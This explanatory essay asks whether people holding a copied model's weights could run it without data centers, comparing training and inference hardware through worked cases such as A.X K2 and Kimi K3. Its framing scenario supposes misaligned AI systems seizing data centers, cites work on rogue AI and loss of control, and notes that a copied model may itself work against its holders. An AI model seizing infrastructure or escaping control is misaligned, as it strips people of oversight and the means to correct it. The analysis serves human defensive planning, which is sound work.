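# Could people without data centers run a captured AI model? Training hardware and running hardware compared

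## What would people with a copied model need in order to run it?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which fit in a file that anyone with access can copy. Companies run their strongest models in data centers, buildings full of chips called accelerators that specialise in the arithmetic of AI. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs). In the scenario considered here, misaligned AI systems, whose aims are not the ones their developers intended, have taken control of the large data centers. Some people outside, called the holders here, have a copy of a capable model's weights, called the captured model. Could the holders run it, and would it help them against the systems in the data centers?

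People with a copy of a model's weights would also need computers with enough memory to load the weights and calculate with them, and the computers best suited to this are in the data centers they have lost. A captured rifle, by comparison, needs only ammunition. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an online forum discussion and not a historian's account, mentions that the Māori of New Zealand quickly took up firearms through trade and held off larger British forces in several battles. Running a captured model without data centers is worth considering only because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. The research institute Epoch AI speaks of tens of thousands of GPUs for training and a few dozen for each running instance.

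The scenario makes the strong assumption that the weights are complete, unencrypted and usable. A leak is plausible, because RAND, the American policy research organisation, judged that protecting weights properly would take investment well beyond the default trajectory. But holders with only half the file, or with an encrypted file and no key, could not run the model. They would also need the small files that accompany the weights, such as the description of the model's design, and software that can run that design. Even then, the model might not be usable because of how it behaves. If the systems in the data centers are misaligned, a copy may be too, and its holders would be better off with no model than with one that works against them.

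There seems to be no published study of this exact case, though the writing on loss of control is scattered and one may exist. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper about a hostile AI that has spread around the world, is probably the closest work. Vermeer considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and using specialised AI tools to hunt down the rogue system. He calls the tools speculative and doubts that anyone can know how well they would work against a sophisticated opponent. He also warns that the electromagnetic pulse could cripple humanity's own computers, which people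 might need to fight the AI.

Other work does not fully match this scenario. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played a committee advising the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, so they had a functioning government behind them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once a single powerful AI system is loose, people may be unable to regain control. If that is right, people with a copied model have poor prospects whatever hardware they own. In *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes a magazine's account of his own plan for the collapse of civilisation, which involves no adversary and consists of a USB stick with a couple of freely available models on it.

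*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers nearly the same facts from the point of view of governments trying to contain a model. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the ability to restrain AI, and he fears that they could not contain a dangerous model once someone had trained it. The published weights of the top open models take up only about 1 terabyte and are easy to copy, and nobody can readily verify that every copy is gone. These facts would all help the holders of a copied model. But the paper is about whether a model could escape control at all, not how much work it would do for the holders. Evidence on that has to come from engineers who wanted to serve customers cheaply and from hobbyists who wanted a large model at home.

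### How a model writes one token

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For example, "unbelievable" may break into "un", "believe" and "able", according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. The glossary defines parameters as all the values a model learns, and weights as a subset of them. In practice, nearly all parameters are weights, and people use the two words interchangeably.

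Toy-100 is an invented model with 100 billion weights, used here to make the quantities easier to follow. Each weight takes up 2 bytes, a common format, so the file is 200 gigabytes (GB). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes current language models as stacks of identical layers, and Toy-100 has 50 of them. To produce a token, the machine turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them up through the stack. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms the result. The top of the stack outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Generating a 500-word page takes nearly 700 passes through the stack.

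Many large models are mixtures of experts. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) explains that such a model replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that selects only a few of them for each token. Suppose Toy-100 has 50 layers with 64 experts each, every expert has 30 million weights, and the router selects 4 experts per layer. The selected experts then contain 6 billion weights in total. Another 4 billion weights, mostly for attention, are used for every token. Toy-100 therefore has 10 billion active parameters, the weights used to compute one token, but the machine must store all 100 billion.

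Patel and Singh state that all experts in a mixture-of-experts model must remain in memory. The router chooses experts anew for every token in every layer, so a single paragraph on one subject can use a large share of them. The USCC glossary says such a model uses the parts most relevant to a given task, which might wrongly suggest that people with a copy could discard the rest. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral 8×7B, an open model with 12.9 billion active parameters and 46.7 billion in total. It needs 93.4 GB for its weights, even though each token uses little more than a quarter of them.

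### Why reading memory takes longer than arithmetic

The machine that runs Toy-100 in this example is also invented. Its memory can hold the whole file, and its processor can read 1,000 GB per second from that memory, a rate called memory bandwidth. The processor can also perform 100 trillion FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Each active weight requires about 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. Toy-100 therefore needs 20 billion FLOP per token, which take the machine 0.2 milliseconds. The machine must also fetch the 10 billion active weights (20 GB) from memory, which takes 20 milliseconds at 1,000 GB per second. The two jobs overlap, so the slower one limits the speed. The machine can generate at most 50 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle 99 percent of the time.

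Engineers express this with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review. The rate of arithmetic that a machine can sustain is at most

min(P, B × I),

where P is its peak arithmetic rate, B its memory bandwidth and I the number of FLOP that the task performs for each byte it reads. Toy-100 performs 20 billion FLOP on 20 billion bytes, so I is 1. The invented machine would need an I of 100 before its arithmetic became the limit. *ThAME* (2026), a proposal for a new accelerator, gives the same diagnosis for real mixture-of-experts models: fetching expert weights for every token uses up the bandwidth while the computing units wait. The traffic is expensive in electricity as well. By Patel and Singh's figures, a fetch from memory outside the chip costs hundreds of times the energy of an arithmetic operation.

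All this describes decode, the phase in which a model writes its answer token by token. In the earlier phase, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the machine can process all its tokens through a layer together and use each weight many times per fetch. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, Toy-100 needs at least 200 trillion FLOP, or 2 seconds of arithmetic, while reading all 200 GB of weights once takes 0.2 seconds, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Writing 10,000 tokens on the same machine takes more than 3 minutes.

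The hardware that matters most to the holders therefore depends on the job. Summarising many captured documents depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while writing software or long plans depends mainly on memory bandwidth. With only one machine, they would have to run both phases on it, and *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* notes that long prefill jobs can then delay answers already being generated.

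A running model also needs working memory. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and to avoid recomputing two lists of numbers (a "key" and a "value") for every earlier token, the machine stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Patel and Singh give its size for one conversation, at 2 bytes per number, as

2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes,

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), d the length of each list and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 stands for keys and values, the last for the bytes. With 50 layers, 8 heads and lists of 128 numbers, Toy-100 stores about 205 kilobytes per token. That is 2 GB after 10,000 tokens and 20 GB after 100,000. The machine must reread the entire cache for every token it writes, so by then it is fetching 40 GB each time, and the speed has fallen from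 50 tokens per second to about 25.

### Fit, speed and scale

Whether the weights fit in the available memory comes first, since a model that does not fit hardly runs at all. There is some give in this. The holders could keep part of the weights on a slower disk and fetch them as needed, which engineers call offloading, but they would pay for it in speed. Patel and Singh calculated what several older models require, at 2 bytes per number:

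| Model | Weights | KV cache, about 4,000 tokens | KV cache, about 131,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 350 GB | 19.3 GB | 618 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.4 GB | 2.1 GB | 68.7 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.5 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.3 GB | 42.9 GB |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 93.4 GB | 0.5 GB | 17.2 GB |

The last column is partly hypothetical, because several of these models cannot handle texts of that length, but it shows how much the cache size depends on a model's design. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, yet Llama 3's cache is a quarter as large because groups of its attention heads share their keys and values. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses the keys and values further, to roughly a tenth of what the oldest design needs. Holders cannot easily change the design afterwards. For a much larger open model, Llama 3.1 405B, *Understanding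 Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives 500 kilobytes per token, or 50 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens. Frontier models also far exceed the memory of any single chip, as Patel and Singh point out, so in practice the holders need several chips and fast links between them.

The hardware must produce tokens fast enough to be useful, and how fast that is depends on the task. A person reads at roughly five or six tokens per second, but many recent models write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. If a hard problem takes 20,000 tokens, the hypothetical machine needs about 7 minutes, while a machine that produces 1 token per second needs five and a half hours. A five-and-a-half-hour delay might be tolerable when designing a vaccine, but it would make the model useless for defending a network under attack.

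The holders look weakest on scale, meaning whether they can run enough copies at once. Their opponent may be running millions of copies, and it can also get more work from each chip through batching, so comparing chip counts would understate the gap. A machine that serves many requests together can read a weight once and apply it to all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the limits of batching. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of requests while the number of weight reads does not, so a large enough batch keeps the arithmetic units busy. But every request still has its own KV cache, which has to be read separately.

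Mixtures of experts gain less from small batches because different tokens use different experts. If 64 short conversations run together on Toy-100 and the router spreads tokens evenly across experts, nearly every expert is in use at every step, so the machine must read almost the full 200 GB. It then produces roughly 300 tokens per second in total, six times what a single conversation gets alone, but each conversation slows to about 5 tokens per second. The holders could do this too if they had spare memory for 64 caches and work that divides into 64 parts. If they have one urgent problem whose steps depend on each other, they can run only one conversation, and the processor is idle 99 percent of the time.

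## How much less hardware does running a model take than training it?

During training, a model reads existing text and predicts each next token, and the training software then adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The prediction uses the same forward pass through the layers that a finished model uses to write, which takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. *CWM* (2025), a paper about an open model for writing code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the software must calculate the effects of both the weights and each layer's inputs. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per active weight for every token read.

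With N for the number of active parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the arithmetic comes to roughly

training run: 6 × N × D

one generated token: 2 × N.

Dividing the arithmetic used in training by the arithmetic needed to generate one token gives 3D, where D is the number of tokens the model was trained on. Training therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating three times that many tokens, regardless of the model's size.

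Both formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6. The formulas leave out the compute used for attention, which grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts this at typically under 10 percent of the total compute for the models it covers. "Training" here means only the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about 10 percent went to the final runs of released models. The holders of a captured model avoid all of that spending, including what went to failed experiments.

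### A worked case: A.X K2

SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, released the open model A.X K2 in August 2026 as part of a government programme to build national AI models. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), pre-training, the long first stage that produces most of a model's abilities, used about 8.2 trillion tokens and took about 70 days on 512 of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips.

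The pre-training run therefore took 6 × 33 billion × 8.2 trillion FLOP, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴. Generating one token takes 66 billion FLOP, so the run used as much arithmetic as generating 24.6 trillion tokens. A single copy generating 50 tokens per second would need more than 15,000 years to produce that many.

The hardware figures provide a check on the formula's estimate. At the lower of the two speeds NVIDIA (2026) lists for 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 can perform 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 70 days, 512 such chips could perform at most 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run used about 12 percent of their theoretical capacity. That is low, but SK Telecom attributes the gap between theoretical and actual speed partly to communication between chips and uneven loads. The chips also repeated part of the forward pass to save memory, and the formula does not count that extra computation.

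The 3D ratio is based on arithmetic, and it overstates how much more chip time training takes than running the model. SK Telecom timed the finished model at 8 bits per weight on one server with eight B200s, sending it 32 requests at once. With prompts of 64,000 to 120,000 tokens, the server processed between 10,600 and 12,300 tokens per second, nearly all of them prompt tokens. During pre-training, each server of the same size averaged about 21,000 tokens per second, although every token required at least three times as much arithmetic. The comparison is rough, since most of the training texts were only 4,096 tokens long. Still, at the speeds SK Telecom measured, the chip time used for pre-training would have processed 4 to 5 trillion tokens in ordinary use, well short of 24.6 trillion. Running a single conversation at a time would use the chips far less efficiently than SK Telecom's test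 did.

### How many chips hold the finished model

SK Telecom distributes A.X K2 with most weights stored in 8 bits, or 1 byte, each. The technical report gives 646 GB as the minimum memory for running the model, which is too little to hold 688 billion bytes of weights. The model's web page, SK Telecom's *A.X K2*, lists the file size as 647 gibibytes (GiB), a unit about 7 percent larger than the gigabyte, so the report's figure is most likely also in GiB and mislabeled as GB. Once loaded, the weights take up 656 GiB, or about 704 GB.

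A B200 has 180 GB of memory, according to the specifications for NVIDIA's eight-chip server. Four would hold the loaded weights with 16 GB to spare, which leaves little for the KV cache. SK Telecom advises at least 800 GiB in total, which requires five B200s. But the usual software divides the attention heads equally among the chips, and A.X K2's 64 heads can't be split equally among five. An example command in SK Telecom's *A.X K2 DSpark*, the page for an add-on that speeds up the model, runs the model on eight GPUs.

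Another version stores most of its weights in 4 bits, which makes it somewhat less accurate. It needs at least 370 GiB of memory (about 397 GB), which three B200s could hold. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 NVFP4*, the page for this version, recommends four.

The 8-bit model runs on a sixty-fourth of the 512 chips used for training, and the 4-bit model runs on less than a hundredth. People with only older hardware would need more chips. SK Telecom estimates that twelve or more cards with 80 GB each could replace the newer ones. GPUs that cannot calculate in 8 bits have to expand the weights to 2 bytes each, which raises the memory needed to about 1.4 terabytes (TB).

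A well-trained model is more useful to its captors than a hastily trained one of the same design, and it needs no more hardware to run. Increasing D, the amount of training text, increases the compute needed for training but not the compute needed to generate each token or the size of the file. SK Telecom acknowledges that its limited budget left A.X K2 modestly behind similar-sized models with more training compute. Training the same design on ten times as much text would have taken ten times as much compute, and the resulting model would still fit on the same eight chips.

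### Memory, links and time

Those eight chips could not have trained A.X K2, because the data structures needed for training would not fit in their memory. Even if they had fit, the run would have taken about 12 years at the same speed per chip.

For every weight, whether or not it is active for a given token, training software stores several numbers where a running copy stores one:

- a precise master copy of the weight, because each adjustment is so small that a coarse format would round it away (4 bytes in A.X K2's case);
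- the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment (4 bytes);
- the optimizer state, two running averages that smooth the adjustments over time (2 bytes each).

That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 8.3 TB for the whole model, compared with roughly 0.7 TB to run it at 8 bits. That data would fill the memory of 46 B200s before training began.

The backward pass also needs the activations, which are the intermediate results of every layer from the forward pass. A running model can discard these after each layer, apart from the keys and values in its cache, but in training they accumulate for every token in the batch. SK Telecom's engineers discarded most of them and recalculated them when the backward pass reached each layer. This added roughly one more forward pass, so training took closer to 8 FLOP per active weight than 6. It was still faster overall because the freed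 memory let each chip handle more text at once.

| A.X K2 | Pre-training | Running, 8 bits | Running, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory before activations or cache | 8.3 TB | 0.70 TB | 0.40 TB |
| Fewest B200s with that much memory | 46 | 4 | 3 |
| B200s in practice | 512 | 8 | 4 |
| Copies that 512 B200s could run | – | 64 | 128 |

Training chips must also exchange data constantly. SK Telecom split the model across groups of 64 chips and ran eight groups side by side, each on different text. At the end of each step, the groups had to combine their gradients so that they all continued with the same weights. A step covered about 64 million tokens for most of the run, which works out to more than 120,000 steps of less than a minute each. At 4 bytes per gradient, a full set takes up about 2.8 TB.

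Even in the engineers' purpose-built cluster, the connections between servers were slower than those inside each server. The engineers therefore kept the traffic between experts inside each eight-chip server, where NVIDIA's links carry 14.4 TB per second in total. They list this among the model's limitations because it kept them from trying designs that spread the experts more widely.

Chips running a model pass each other intermediate results but, unlike chips training one, don't have to combine gradients. Between layers, A.X K2 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which take up about 14 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. If the whole model fits in one server, its holders don't need a fast network between servers.

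Training also has to continue for a long time. Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's large training clusters, writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that specialists watched the machines around the clock, partly because the hardware was so new that it failed in ways nobody had documented. He adds that a run can go wrong after weeks of apparent stability and leave a useless model. Developers save checkpoints, so a power cut need not destroy everything, but to resume training they need the optimizer state as well as the weights. If a finished model crashes while running, its holders lose the conversations in progress and load the file again.

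### Fine-tuning

People holding a copy of the model might want to alter it, for instance to teach it about their own equipment. They could do this by fine-tuning, which continues training on a much smaller amount of text. Fine-tuning needs about as much total arithmetic as running the model, but it can need about as much memory as training.

SK Telecom fine-tuned A.X K2 on about 60.6 billion tokens of example conversations, equal to 0.7 percent of the pre-training text. By the 6ND formula, this takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. At the pre-training speed, 512 chips would finish in about 12 hours and 64 chips in about four days. The real job would take longer because the examples were packed into sequences of 128,000 tokens, which need more computation for attention and more memory for activations. Updating every weight still requires 12 bytes of memory per weight, so one eight-chip server is too small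 even for a small amount of text.

Adapter methods avoid most of this. LoRA, the best known, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so only those need gradients and optimizer state. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, estimates that LoRA needs about 1.5 times the memory of running the model and full fine-tuning about 4 times, though this is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. By that estimate, LoRA on A.X K2 at 8 bits would need about 1.1 TB, which would fit in the eight-chip server's 1.44 TB. Spheron's estimate for full fine-tuning is below the 8.3 TB that SK Telecom's own number formats imply, so its LoRA figure may be too low as well.

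Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones, involves both running and training the model. SK Telecom used about 100,000 prompts and generated 16 answers to each at a time. Generating the answers took most of the time, so its engineers built a separate system for fast generation alongside the one that updated the weights. Holders of a captured model would need hardware for both generation and weight updates to do the same at full scale.

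### Larger models

A.X K2 is a large model, but its training run was small by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 300 times A.X K2's total. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest run of mid-2026 was probably above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though this is an extrapolation and not an estimate for any particular model.

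At the speed SK Telecom achieved per chip, a training run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 160,000 B200s for 70 days. A developer that got three times as much work out of each chip would need a little over 50,000, which is consistent with the tens of thousands of GPUs in Epoch AI's general statement. If each running copy needs a few dozen GPUs, training takes around a thousand times as many chips as running one copy, compared with 64 times as many for A.X K2 at 8 bits.

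However, the ratio of training chips to running chips depends partly on how quickly the developer wants to finish training. Lockwood points out that a job which takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000, so the same model can have a ratio ten times larger. Companies have both lengthened their training runs and enlarged their clusters, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

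The number of chips per copy is also uncertain for the largest models. Lockwood estimates that one copy of a very large OpenAI model from early 2025 needed about 120 GPUs. He bases this on its price per token, which was 15 times that of the company's mainstream model, and on the assumption that OpenAI had sized the mainstream model to fit on one eight-GPU server. Prices are weak evidence about hardware, because a company may charge more for reasons unrelated to cost. If he is right, a captured model of that kind would need 15 servers with fast links between them, which is far more than a few dozen chips. OpenAI withdrew that model within months, and Lockwood argues that companies have since preferred smaller models that are cheaper to serve. The holders' chances of running a captured model therefore depend a good deal on its size.

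### An older rule of thumb

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) found that the compute for one inference, meaning one pass through the model to produce one token, was usually close to the square root of the training compute, with considerable variation. For example, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for an inference. The square root of the training figure is about 5.5 × 10¹¹, so the rule overestimates the inference compute by less than a factor of two.

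For A.X K2 the rule fails badly. The square root of 1.6 × 10²⁴ is about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP, while a token actually costs 6.6 × 10¹⁰, about one nineteenth as much. The two formulas explain why. Dividing the square root of 6ND by 2N gives

√(1.5 × D / N),

so the rule holds only when a model reads about as many tokens as it has active parameters. GPT-3 read fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. By the standard that Villalobos and Atkinson themselves call compute-optimal, a model of its size should have read 3.5 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and at that ratio the rule is already wrong by a factor of five. A.X K2 read about 250 tokens per active parameter.

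Its designers did this deliberately, writing that they put inference speed ahead of the most efficient use of training compute. The mixture-of-experts design keeps N small in any case. Commercial developers have the same incentive, because they pay for training once but for inference with every customer request. As a result, the holders of a recent model could generate tokens with much less arithmetic than the 2023 rule suggests, though their memory needs would not shrink in the same way.

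### One copy and a whole deployment

Running one copy of a model takes little computation compared with training it, but running a service for millions of users often takes a lot. Villalobos and Atkinson illustrate the difference with an example in which 300 million people each send one query a day. At 1,000 tokens per query, the service uses about 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size on 3.5 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as generating 10.5 trillion, so a year of service takes about ten times as much arithmetic as the training run.

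Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses OpenAI as an example. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A typical model at the time was trained on around 10 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion, so a year of output and one training run needed about the same amount. The essay argues that the two are close because a developer can, within limits, use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, and the total is lowest when the two are of similar size. Altman's figure is now old and the calculation ignores differences between models, but a rough estimate is enough for this conclusion.

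The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to serve V3 and the related reasoning model R1 to its customers, nearly as many as it had used to train V3.

The holders would not have to train the model, but neither would the systems in the data centers, which already have the weights. Those systems could also use their training chips for inference. The 512 chips that trained A.X K2 could run 64 copies of it at 8 bits. If each copy handled 32 requests at once, as in SK Telecom's speed test, the data centers could handle 2,048 requests at once, compared with 32 for holders with one eight-chip server.

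## What is the smallest installation that runs a frontier-class model at full quality?

A.X K2 fits on one eight-chip server, but SK Telecom itself says the model trails others of its size. People who had copied a leading company's best model would probably have something larger and stronger. The closest public equivalent is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. K3 came close to the strongest closed models. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, so anyone can download them and measure how fast the model runs.

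Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the other models the company tested. Outside testers largely agreed. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, against 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.7 for Claude Opus 4.8.

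Moonshot has since published a successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights became available for independent use in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has the same number of parameters, so it needs about the same hardware. A benchmark table in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, puts it within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. It does worse at attacking software, which the holders might care about more, scoring 74.7 on ExploitBench to Astra's 100. The table includes Moonshot's internal tests, so it probably comes from the company. The rest of this section uses measurements of the original K3, because engineers have published far more of them.

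### The weights

K3 has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which are active for any one token. In all but one layer, the router selects 16 of 896 experts.

The rental company Hyperstack downloaded the model onto four machines, and its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports that the files total 1,560.94 GB on each. Readers may also see 594 GB given as the size of K3. Runpod, another rental company, identifies that figure as the size of a 1-bit version that the firm Unsloth made by compressing the original.

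The 1,560.94 GB file is the full-quality model, even though it is already mostly in 4 bits. Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the model learned to work at that precision. According to Runpod, no 16-bit original exists.

At exactly half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,400 GB. The file is larger because only the selectable experts use 4 bits, while the attention layers and nearly everything else use 2 bytes per weight. How much of the model falls into each group matters for speed as well as for size, and the published dimensions are enough to work it out. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, each expert works on lists of 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. An expert of this type consists of three matrices of that shape, or about 33 million weights. The selectable experts therefore contain

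92 layers × 896 experts × 33.0 million ≈ 2.72 trillion weights.

The 4-bit format, MXFP4, also stores a shared one-byte scale for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The experts then take up about 1,446 GB. That leaves 115 GB of the file for everything else, enough for 57 billion weights at 2 bytes each. The two groups add up to 2.78 trillion weights, matching codepointer's more exact total, so the split is probably right.

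### The working memory

K3 needs little memory for its KV cache. In 69 of its 93 layers, a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention keeps a summary of the text so far that stays the same size as the text grows. Only the other 24 layers store data for every token, and that data is compressed. When Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, the cache took up less than 30 kilobytes per token on each chip.

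Each H100 had about 78 GB available when loading began, and Hyperstack's log accounts for nearly all of it:

| Use of memory on each H100 | GB |
|---|---|
| Weights | 59.6 |
| KV cache and the fixed-size summaries | 7.0 |
| Prepared sequences of chip instructions | about 1.2 |
| Free | 10.3 |

An equal share of the file would have been about 45 GB per chip in the same units, so the loaded weights took up nearly a third more space than the file, probably because the software copies some weights to every chip instead of dividing them. Holders who calculated how many chips they needed by dividing the file size by the memory of one chip would get too few.

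The log from Hyperstack's server shows cache space for only 140,352 tokens, although Hyperstack says that its installation kept K3's full context of a million tokens and the server accepted that setting. Using all the free memory for the cache would have raised its capacity to roughly 540,000 tokens. Runpod, which ran K3 on eight newer chips, chose a limit of 128,000 tokens and up to 16 conversations at once. A limit of 128,000 tokens is still enough for a long book, and a small group might rarely need more.

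### The number of chips

Tensor parallelism, the method that ruled out five chips for A.X K2, gives every chip an equal slice of every layer. K3 has 96 attention heads and represents each token as 7,168 numbers, and the number of chips must divide both evenly. Hyperstack calculates that this allows only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips. With 16 H100s, each chip would have to hold 91 GB of weights but has only about 79 GB of memory, so this method requires 32 H100s.

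The makers of vLLM, free software for running models, list the newer hardware that they support in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*.

| Installation | Total memory | Can it run K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 NVIDIA B200 | 1,440 GB | No, the file alone is larger |
| 8 NVIDIA B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes, vLLM's minimum |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 2,304 GB | Yes, vLLM's minimum for AMD chips |
| 16 NVIDIA B200 | 2,880 GB | Yes |
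| 32 NVIDIA H100 | about 2,720 GB | Yes, in Hyperstack's run |

The smallest documented installation is therefore a single server with eight B300s or eight MI355Xs. Runpod suggests that six or seven B300s might be enough for short texts. Six would hold the file, but neither six nor seven divides K3's dimensions evenly, so the standard method would not work with either number.

This restriction comes from the software. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, so the groups do not have to divide the attention heads among themselves. Hyperstack writes that K3 has no approved way to do this, but the official recipe, vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists an early version with two groups of eight chips. Holders with 24 H100s and a good engineer might get K3 to run, though memory would be very tight.

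Hyperstack's run is the most encouraging result for people who have to use whatever hardware they can find. It used H100s, which went on sale in 2022 and cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, so the software expanded each block of weights to 16 bits during the calculation and then discarded the copy. This slowed the calculation but took up no lasting memory. The four servers communicated over ordinary Ethernet, without a specialised network. The model was answering questions eleven minutes after launch, and it went on to use software tools and interpret an image. Each server needed its own complete copy of the file, 6.2 TB in all.

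Ethernet probably made it slow. With tensor parallelism, the chips have to combine their partial results at least twice in each layer before any of them can continue, or about 186 times per token. If each exchange took a fifth of a millisecond, a guess for ordinary networking between four servers, the exchanges alone would take 37 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to 27 tokens per second.

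### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

For efficiency, Moonshot advises running K3 on at least 64 accelerators with fast links among all of them, eight times vLLM's minimum. This makes sense for a company with many customers. Using 64 chips instead of eight cuts the number of experts each chip must hold per layer from 112 to 14, which frees memory for many more conversations and makes batching work better. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per chip in the setup with the highest total output, though that figure may include prompt tokens. When eight chips serve one person, each contributes about 14 tokens per second.

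A company that pays for chips by the hour cannot afford to use them so inefficiently, but the holders could, because they don't need a low cost per answer. They might also get their answers sooner than Moonshot's customers did. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists K3's public service at 32.9 tokens per second, the slowest of the six models it compares, while vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight chips. Taboga also notes that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers for a time because demand exceeded its capacity, a problem a small group would not have.

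### The limit on speed

In a single conversation, K3 is subject to the same limit as Toy-100:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

K3's 104 billion active parameters take up about 137 GB per token, compared with about 55 GB if all of them were stored at 4 bits each. The 16 selected experts in each of 92 layers contain 48.6 billion weights, which are stored at 4 bits and take up 26 GB. K3 uses the remaining 55 billion or so weights for every token, and at 2 bytes each they take up 111 GB. They include the attention layers, two shared experts per layer that are always on, and the layers that compress tokens for the other experts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures inference speeds, lists the same compressed width of 3,584 and two shared experts.

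K3 therefore reads about 137 GB per token, and four fifths of that comes from 2 percent of its parameters. For short texts, the KV cache adds a negligible amount.

vLLM ran its tests on GB300s, chips of the same generation as the B300. NVIDIA specifies a bandwidth of about 8 TB per second for each.

| | 8 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Combined bandwidth | 64 TB/s | 128 TB/s |
| Highest possible speed | 467 tokens/s | 934 tokens/s |
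| Measured speed | 111 tokens/s | 118 tokens/s |
| Share of the limit | 24% | 13% |

The measured speeds are far below the limit, and doubling the number of chips raised speed by only 6 percent. With 16 chips, reading the weights should take about 1.1 milliseconds per token, but each token took 8.5 milliseconds. Most of that time must go to work that more chips do not speed up. The 93 layers must run one after another, the chips wait for each other in every layer, and starting each small calculation takes time. vLLM's engineers got several of their gains by merging small steps. One such change, at the end of each expert layer, made the whole model 7 to 8 percent faster.

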